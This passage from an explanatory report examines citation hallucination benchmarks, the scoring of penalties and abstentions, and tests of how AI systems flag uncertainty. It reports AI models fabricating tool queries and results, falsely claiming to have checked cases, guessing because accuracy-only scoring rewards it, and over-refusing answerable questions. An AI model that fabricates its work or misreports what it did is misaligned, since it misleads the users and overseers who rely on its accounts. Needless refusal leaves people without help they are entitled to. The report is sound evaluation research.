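| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models still rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That is probably part of the explanation, but new papers are also harder to find online. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before either year. The search tool seems to matter too. Gemini got 83.4% of the details right for recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

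They also tested a fix, a program called clibib that takes an identifier and fetches the matching record from a server run by Zotero, a reference manager, with Crossref as a backup. A model first searched and wrote an entry as before, then revised it using the fetched record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and 0.8% of the results got worse, compared with 4.8% when the model had to search and use clibib in a single stage.

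The real gain may be smaller, because the researchers also used clibib to collect many of the correct answers. The method also needs the right identifier. Given the DOI of a different paper, clibib would return an accurate record of that paper.

### HalluHard

HalluHard is closer to how people use these models, and covers all four steps of the check. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the first answer, another AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

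For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the questions and sampled up to five claims from each answer. The AI judge searched up to five times per claim and read web pages and PDFs in full when necessary. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or the source did not support it.

| Model | Law | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
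| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

Fan and colleagues designed the questions to be hard. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The rates are therefore probably higher than in everyday use. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

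Search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it made no real difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding with search.

The failure rate rose in later turns of the legal, research and medical conversations. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. The rate fell in the coding conversations, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

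The coding figures count answers rather than claims. An answer failed if it contained an invented software package, function or argument. Invented function calls were more common than invented packages, but an invented package name can be more dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for someone to install it.

### How search changes the errors

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references separately. The remaining failures are claims with a correct reference to a source that does not support them.

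| Research questions | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the wrong references from both models. But for GPT-5.2, it barely changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. GPT-5.2's remaining errors are therefore harder to find, since looking up the references would catch only about one in eight of them.

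This probably happens because a search result usually shows a paper's title, authors and link, while the details are in a PDF that the model often cannot open. Opus 4.5 may have done better because it cited more encyclopedias, which it could read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. If so, part of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from choosing easier sources, which would not always be acceptable in professional work.

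Search can also lead a model to give a misattached identifier instead of a fabricated one. If the model finds the wrong paper and copies its details, the DOI will be real and the link will work. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when an entry had the wrong author, year or publication type, the DOI and the journal or conference were usually wrong too, which suggests that the model had copied another paper's record. However, invented details were more common than details from another paper or version. Rao and Callison-Burch tested only models with search, so their results cannot show whether search makes misattached identifiers more common.

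### Legal research products

Companies that sell legal research tools connect a model to their own database of decisions, which should make invented cases rare. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so most of these errors may not involve an invented case.

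Lawyers still quote these figures, which describe products from 2024 and should not be used to judge current ones. HalluHard reuses many of the same study's questions in its legal section. Its failure rates with search, 33.0% and 35.6%, do not show whether the commercial products have improved, even though they look similar to the older results, because they are calculated per claim rather than per response and come from general-purpose models searching the open web.

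### Why the rates differ so much

Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier studies with rates from 14% to 95%. The newer tests vary just as widely:

| Test | Task | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Write a legal document | No such case, or the wrong name for the citation | 1.23% to about 25% of citations |
| Naser | List references on a topic | No close enough match in three databases | 9.3% to 23.8% of references (lower cut-off) |
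| Rao and Callison-Burch | Give the full entry for a named paper, with search | Any detail missing or wrong | 49.1% of entries |
| Fan and colleagues | Answer hard questions with citations | Wrong reference, or a source that does not support the claim | 30.2% to 85.1% on average |

The definition of fabrication alone can change the measured rate several times over. In Naser's data, the same references give a rate of 2.5%, 17.4% or 41.7%, depending on how much a reference must differ from a real paper to count as fabricated. Liu and colleagues' figures would have been higher by an unknown amount if they had also counted real cases that do not support the argument.

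The wording of the request also affects the rate. In Naser's test, the hallucination rate was 74.1% for requests for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. Both figures use the strict cut-off, so the difference between them is more informative than the figures themselves. Asking for references at all may be part of the problem, since Naser's software found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any.

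Another difference is who chooses the source. A model writing a brief can choose famous cases that it recalls well, but when a user asks for a particular paper, that paper may be obscure.

Models fabricate more references on rare topics. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Naser's own test, the strict rate was 26.6% for AI research and 50.1% for structural engineering. A firm working in a narrow specialty should therefore expect worse results than a general benchmark suggests.

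A low error rate per citation can still mean a high error rate per document. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation, if each citation had the same independent chance of being wrong. At the lowest GPT-4o rate, the chance would be 22%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, so the real chances are likely lower, but even a rate of 1% or 2% is too high for a lawyer to file a brief without checking every citation.

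## Why is accuracy alone an incomplete measure?

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" lower it equally. The wrong answer can do more harm, because someone who gets a fabricated citation may file it instead of looking up a real one. In a comparison that OpenAI published in 2025, the model with slightly higher accuracy gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting points for errors reverses that ranking, but the right deduction depends on how much harm an error does, so no single score suits every job.

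### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If those questions were requests for citations, a lawyer using o4-mini would receive 99 citations, 75 of them false. With GPT-5-thinking-mini, the lawyer would receive 48, 26 of them false.

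To take errors into account, we can give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deduct L points for a wrong answer. L is the error penalty. The score per 100 questions is then the number right minus L times the number wrong:

| Error penalty | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | A system that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| L = 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| L = 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

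With no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), the score is just accuracy. The two models tie when L is 2/49, or about 0.04, so even a penalty of a twentieth of a point puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. A system that never answers scores higher than both models at L = 1, and much higher at L = 3. Someone who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would therefore do better not to ask either model these questions.

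These figures are a poor guide to how often current systems are wrong in everyday use, because SimpleQA's questions are obscure (one asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president) and both models are from 2025.

### Why guessing always pays

Under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best choice. The proof takes two lines:

1. An abstention always scores 0.
2. A guess with probability p of being right scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, which is more than 0 if the guess has any chance at all.

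Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. It holds whatever probability the model gives each possible answer of being right, because at least one answer must have some chance.

Suppose a model recalls which volume of a law report contains a case, but not the page, and the volume has 1,500 pages. A random page number has an expected score of about 0.0007, while leaving the page out scores 0. A benchmark that measures only accuracy therefore rewards the model for guessing, even though the guess is almost certainly wrong.

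### From a penalty to a threshold

With an error penalty, guessing pays only if the model is confident enough. A guess with probability p of being right now has an average score of:

p − L × (1 − p)

This is more than 0 when p > L − L × p. Adding L × p to both sides gives p × (1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when p is above the confidence threshold:

t = L / (1 + L)

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t |
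|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The idea of penalising errors is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed how a pattern-recognition system should trade errors against rejections, the cases it declines to classify. Kalai and colleagues cite this work for the practice of penalising errors. Some school exams have also used negative marking. If a multiple-choice question has five options, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a blind guess scores zero on average.

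A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t = 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% confident, the same threshold as with L = 3. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, in which an error scores −0.75/0.25, or −3.

The threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is a good guide to how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident in everything would answer every question at L = 3, however often it was wrong.

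### Choosing a penalty for professional work

A profession can estimate L by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a lookup. Let c be the cost of finding the identifier without AI, and D the average cost of relying on a wrong one. If the system abstains, the user pays c. A right answer saves c. A wrong answer also saves the lookup at first, but then costs D, so it leaves the user worse off by D − c. If we count the saving from a right answer as 1 point:

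L = (D − c) / c and t = 1 − c/D

In an invented example, a lawyer needs 10 minutes to find a suitable citation. If a colleague catches wrong citations at the final review and each takes 40 minutes to fix, L is 30/10 = 3 and the threshold is 75%. If nobody catches them before filing and each leads to an average loss of 1,000 minutes through corrections, explanations and penalties, L is 99 and the threshold is 99%.

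If the lawyer instead checks every citation straight away, which takes 2 minutes, a right answer saves 8 minutes rather than 10. A wrong one wastes only the 2 minutes spent checking, because the lawyer then finds the right citation just as they would have if the system had abstained. L is 2/8 = 0.25, and the threshold is only 20%. Firms should therefore want a system that guesses fairly freely if they check everything and one that rarely answers if they check nothing.

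This assumes that the check catches every error. If 2% of wrong citations slip through and each of those wastes 1,000 minutes, the average loss from a wrong answer rises from 2 minutes to almost 22. L then rises to about 2.7 and the threshold to 73%. Misattached identifiers can easily slip through because their links work.

### What popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, list how each one treats "I don't know":

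| Benchmark | How it scores answers | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | An AI grader compares the answer with the correct one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice, or comparison by an AI grader | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
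| SWE-bench | The model's code change must pass software tests | None |
| WildBench | An AI grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 | Some |

Even WildBench may reward guessing. Its grading instructions give an unhelpful answer 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a made-up answer. AI graders also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which adds to the incentive to guess.

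The survey is small, and the leaderboards have changed since. Right-or-wrong scoring is also less of a problem for some of these tests than others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced a benchmark with an error penalty, distinguishes factual questions, where a model should never make up an answer, from tasks such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer finds out immediately when a program fails its tests, but a fabricated case citation can go unnoticed until the other side looks for it.

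Kalai and colleagues argue that these incentives help explain why hallucinations persist after further training. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, so a change that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy makes a model look worse. The argument is plausible, and the proof shows that the incentive exists, but the survey doesn't show how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA and was less accurate than the older o4-mini. Companies can evidently accept a slightly lower score on at least some tests.

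### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adapt to a penalty that is hidden from it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the question. For example, a question could end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the note instructs the model to make its best guess.

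The researchers tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple technique for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, independently, then sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried the technique on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

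They first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1, so rounding may put them off by a point:

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
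| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but also reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then stated the penalty in each question. The scores are averages per question:

| Model | L = 0, no check | L = 0, with check | L = 1, no check | L = 1, with check |
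|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With open rubrics, the check improved every score, and it also helped at L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 0, however, the question told the model never to abstain, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The experiment therefore doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy, and the proof rules that out.

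Most of the check's benefit at L = 1 also came from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the check still raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models about the penalty had a separate benefit because they adjusted to it. Without the check, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

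All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still gave too many answers that were less likely to be right than the threshold required. At L = 3 and L = 9, every model scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model to answer only if it is 90% sure is therefore not a reliable safeguard on its own, at least for these models.

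Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison between o4-mini and its successor:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without a stated rule came from caution, not a lack of knowledge. The caution was also well placed, because when told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 of them right. At that 9% success rate, the extra guesses would be worth making only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.1.

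### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers in its main score. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.

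The models can't search the web, so the benchmark tests only what they can recall. The instructions tell them to say so if they don't know the answer or need more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. The instructions don't specify how much better, so they disclose only part of the rubric.

A second AI model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. But section numbers, version numbers and other numeric identifiers must match exactly. In one of the grader's worked examples, the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, and "1.5" is incorrect.

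Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions.
- Hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.
- Net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. This is the score at L = 1, on a scale from −100 to 100.

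When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a system that declined every question would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which means it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but came first, with a net score of 4.8, because it abstained more often.

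#### The results in late 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and the rise probably understates the improvement because the new version is harder for most models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions, removing the 600 it had published and those that no longer distinguished between models.

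Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% wrongly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%, so about one in eight of its full answers was wrong. Although it had the best net score, its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it got wrong rather than abstaining or answering partially, was 12/21, or about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

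Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy must be below about 66%, or its net score would exceed 64, the third-highest result. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much less likely to guess when it can't answer correctly.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on the penalty. At L = 9, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a system that never answers. Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it at a penalty of about 1.2 if Gemini's accuracy is close to 66%, or about 4 if its accuracy is only 40%. These calculations assume that telling the models about the higher penalty wouldn't change their behavior. The open-rubric experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 would probably abstain more, though perhaps not enough.

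#### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B. A model can get such a rate by knowing very little and declining almost everything. The table compares Fable 5.2 with three invented systems, each answering 100 questions:

| System | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
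| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Tiny model that declines nearly everything | 3 | 8 | 89 | 8% | −5 |
| System that always answers and is almost always right | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 98 |
| System that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The tiny model has a hallucination rate of 8%, but 8 of its 11 answers are wrong. The third system makes only one mistake, but it has the worst possible hallucination rate because that mistake is its only response that was not correct.

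An extra right answer can make the hallucination rate worse. If Fable 5.2 had correctly answered one of the nine questions on which it abstained or gave a partial answer, its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 responses that were not correct, instead of 21, and its rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Its score would also fall slightly on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models. The index gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for the hallucination rate.

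The net score avoids this problem but hides other differences. A system with 50 right and 50 wrong answers has the same net score as one that never answers. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong, partial and declined responses is more useful, because readers can then calculate a score with whatever penalty suits their work.

Averages across subjects can hide differences too. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A hospital and a law firm using the same benchmark could reasonably have chosen different models.

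### Objections to penalising errors

Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask for a citation, so a test with an open rubric, which does state one, may not show how a system behaves in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions are more realistic in this respect. But a firm can set a confidence threshold in its AI system's standing instructions. It makes sense to test a system without a stated penalty, to see its default behaviour, and with several different penalties, to see whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

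Dividing responses into right, wrong and declined is also crude. A lawyer might find "I think it's in volume 925, but check the page" more useful than either a confident citation or a refusal. Such an answer would probably be hard to grade under AA-Omniscience. In one of its grading examples, the reply to a question about who proposed a thought experiment is that the model doesn't know, but it could have been one of two philosophers. The reply counts as not attempted, even though one of the two names is right. Kalai and colleagues call their own three categories a "false trichotomy", but argue that they are better than only right and wrong. The problem is smaller for identifiers than for essays or advice, because a complete identifier either matches the registry or doesn't.

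A single penalty also treats all errors alike, when some do far more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Among identifiers, misattached ones are harder to catch than fabricated ones. The solution is to give each kind of error its own penalty, which can change the ranking. Here are two invented systems:

| | Right | Fabricated | Misattached | Score with L = 3 for both | Score with L = 0.25 for fabricated and 9 for misattached |
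|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 10 | 2 | 24 | 39.5 |
| System B | 60 | 2 | 8 | 30 | −12.5 |

System B makes fewer errors in total, so it is better if all errors are equally serious. But if the firm's software automatically rejects identifiers that match nothing, System A is much better. Some professional tests already penalize serious errors much more heavily. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, any material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement.

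Web search removes many errors, but OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are too ambiguous or have no available answer. Even better models with search will therefore sometimes need to abstain. For example, a lawyer may ask for a case supporting an argument that no court has ever accepted. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards inventing a case. Recognizing when to abstain may also be easier than answering correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

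Finally, too much caution makes a system useless. A high penalty for errors doesn't solve this, because it may give every available system a negative score and rank one that never answers first. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of their benchmark could deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. But the lower penalty only suits users for whom an error does about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Other users can compare the right answers lost through caution with the errors it prevents. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check lost Grok 4 about 13 right answers per hundred questions and prevented about 32 wrong ones, so it was worth using at any penalty above about 0.4 points per error. For GPT-5, which lost only 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong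 ones, the break-even penalty was about 0.2.

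## How do you test whether a system flags uncertainty or declines to answer?

The test needs some questions that the system should answer and some that it shouldn't. A system that declines everything would get a perfect score on the second kind while answering none of the first, so neither score means much alone. AbstentionBench, a large test from 2025, found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining. AI companies have since reported improvements, mostly on their own tests, but two of Anthropic's 2026 models gave more wrong answers than their predecessors.

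### Questions that tempt a system to guess

Each test question below has a control, which is an ordinary question of a similar form.

| Kind | Test question | Good response | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier that does not exist | What did the court decide in 1187 F.3d 204? | There is no such volume | What did the court decide in 678 F. Supp. 3d 443? (It sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*) |
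| False premise | Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case? | She didn't; she joined the majority | Why did Chief Justice Roberts dissent in *Obergefell*? |
| Real but obscure | What is the PubMed number of Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA? | 13054692, or "I don't know" | What is the ICD-10-CM code for type 2 diabetes without complications? (E11.9) |
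| Missing fact | How long does an injured person have to sue? | Where, and for what kind of injury? | How long does an injured airline passenger have to sue under the Montreal Convention? (Two years) |

Without the controls, a system could pass by declining every question about a dissent or a page number.

When a test needs a non-existent identifier, it is safer to pick a number outside the range in use, because an invented number in a full registry usually leads to something real. The third series of the Federal Reporter ended at volume 999, so volume 1187 can't exist. But PubMed is still growing, so a number that is unused today may belong to a real article next year.

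A false premise is worth testing both directly and indirectly. For its April 2026 system card (a report that accompanies a new model) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made up concepts, theories and research. It asked models whether each one existed, then asked a question that assumed it did, such as how people usually apply it. A model failed if it rejected the invention when asked directly but accepted it when answering the indirect question. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card's charts, gives honesty rates of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates measure consistency, so a model that accepted the invention both times would count as consistent, even though a lawyer would still end up with a fake case. For identifiers, the response to the indirect question matters more.

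When a test uses obscure questions, its answer key has to be right, or correct answers will be marked wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* because the original had wrong labels, repeated questions and too many questions on some topics.

The easiest way to write a question with a missing fact is to delete something from a complete one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this by copying mathematics and science problems and removing everything before the final question in each copy. Every unanswerable problem therefore has an answerable version to compare it with.

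Anthropic also tested two situations, with 500 prompts each. In one, the request lacked something, such as an attachment the user mentioned but never attached. In the other, the request required a tool the model didn't have, such as one for querying a database. Earlier Claude models often wrote a fake query and a fake result. This resembles ChatGPT's claim in *Mata* that it had double-checked a case. A law firm can test for this kind of fabrication by asking a system without Westlaw access to run a Westlaw search.

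Some of these ideas appeared earlier in Med-HALT, a 2023 medical test that included nonsensical questions and asked models to give the titles of articles from their PubMed numbers alone.

### Counting the questions declined

Suppose a system gets 200 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, with these invented results:

| | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 184 | 16 | 200 |
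| Unanswerable | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Three figures summarise the table:

- The system declined 62 of the 100 unanswerable questions, or 62%. Kirichenko and colleagues call this abstention recall.
- It declined 16 of the 200 answerable questions, so its over-refusal rate is at most 8%.
- Of the 78 questions it declined, 62 were unanswerable, which gives an abstention precision of 79%.

The 8% is a maximum because "answerable" only means that an answer exists. If the system didn't know the PubMed number of an obscure paper, it was right to decline. A tester can find the true rate by asking the 16 questions again and telling the system to guess. If it gets 6 right, it declined 6 questions it could have answered, and the over-refusal rate is 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did well by this standard in the SimpleQA experiment described earlier, since few of its extra guesses were right.

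The precision figure depends on the mix of questions. A third of the questions in this test are unanswerable, but the share in ordinary work is probably much smaller. If it were 2%, the system would decline about 908 of 10,000 questions, and only 124 of the declined questions would be unanswerable. Recall and the over-refusal rate don't change with the mix, so they are better for comparing systems.

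The table also leaves out whether the 184 answers were right. A full report would split them into right and wrong.

### Not knowing and not being allowed

A system can also decline because its developer doesn't want it to discuss a subject. If it replies "I can't give legal advice" to the question about Justice Ginsburg, it hasn't identified the false premise, but a careless grader might count the reply as a success. The control exposes the mistake, because the system will probably give the same reply about Chief Justice Roberts. Graders should record the reason for declining and count policy refusals separately.

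AbstentionBench covers questions that nobody could answer definitively, rather than refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. In system cards, "over-refusal" often refers to the policy kind. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, it means refusing a request that is unlikely to cause harm. A low over-refusal rate in that sense doesn't show that the model rarely claims not to know things it does know.

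Some products also have separate safety filters. Anthropic's filters can block a request to Fable 5.1 or pass it to a less capable model. A hospital testing Fable 5.1 on infectious disease questions could therefore be measuring the filter or the other model's knowledge.

### Scoring confidence given as a number

If a system gives a percentage with each answer, two standard formulas compare the percentages with the results. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and measures how far each group's average confidence is from its accuracy:

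ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum covers all the groups, n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. The Brier score works on single answers instead:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a system gives ten case citations. It is 90% confident in five of them, and three are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, and each group contains half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. For the Brier score:

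| Confidence | Result | Number | (q − y)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 90% | Wrong | 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 60% | Right | 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60% | Wrong | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 |

The total is 3.05, so the Brier score is 0.305. The two wrong answers at 90% contribute more than half of it.

ECE can be perfect even when the confidence figures are useless. The next table compares this system with two others that also get five of ten citations right. AUC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with ties counting as half.

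| System | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 50% confident in everything | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% confident in five (four right), 20% in five (one right) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The second and third systems are both perfectly calibrated, but only the third helps a lawyer decide which citations to check first. A test should therefore report the Brier score or AUC as well as ECE. It also needs far more than ten answers, because one lucky guess in a group of five moves that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

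### Scoring hedges

Most systems express doubt in words. The simplest way to score this is to mark each answer as flagged or not, and then compare how often the system flags its wrong answers and its right ones. Suppose two systems each give 100 citations, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Difference | Wrong if flagged | Wrong if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
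| "AI can make mistakes" on every answer | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 points | 20% | No such answers |
| Selective flags | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 50 points | 60% | 10% |

The blanket disclaimer flags every wrong answer, but it gets no credit because it also flags every right one. A reader who sees it still expects 20% of the citations to be wrong. With selective flags, the reader knows that a flagged citation is six times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

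Testers should decide in advance what counts as a flag, and the person marking the flags shouldn't know which answers are right. For identifiers, a flag should refer to a particular item. "Check the page number" beside one citation counts, but "please verify all citations" at the end of a memo is a blanket disclaimer.

To score individual phrases, a tester can first measure how often each one accompanies a right answer in a trial run. If 70% of the answers with "I believe" are right, the tester treats "I believe" as 70% confidence in the main test and calculates the Brier score as usual. The trial run should use the same kind of question as the main test, because Liu and Cohan found that such estimates for GPT-5 were much less accurate on other sets of questions.

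### Plotting errors against questions answered

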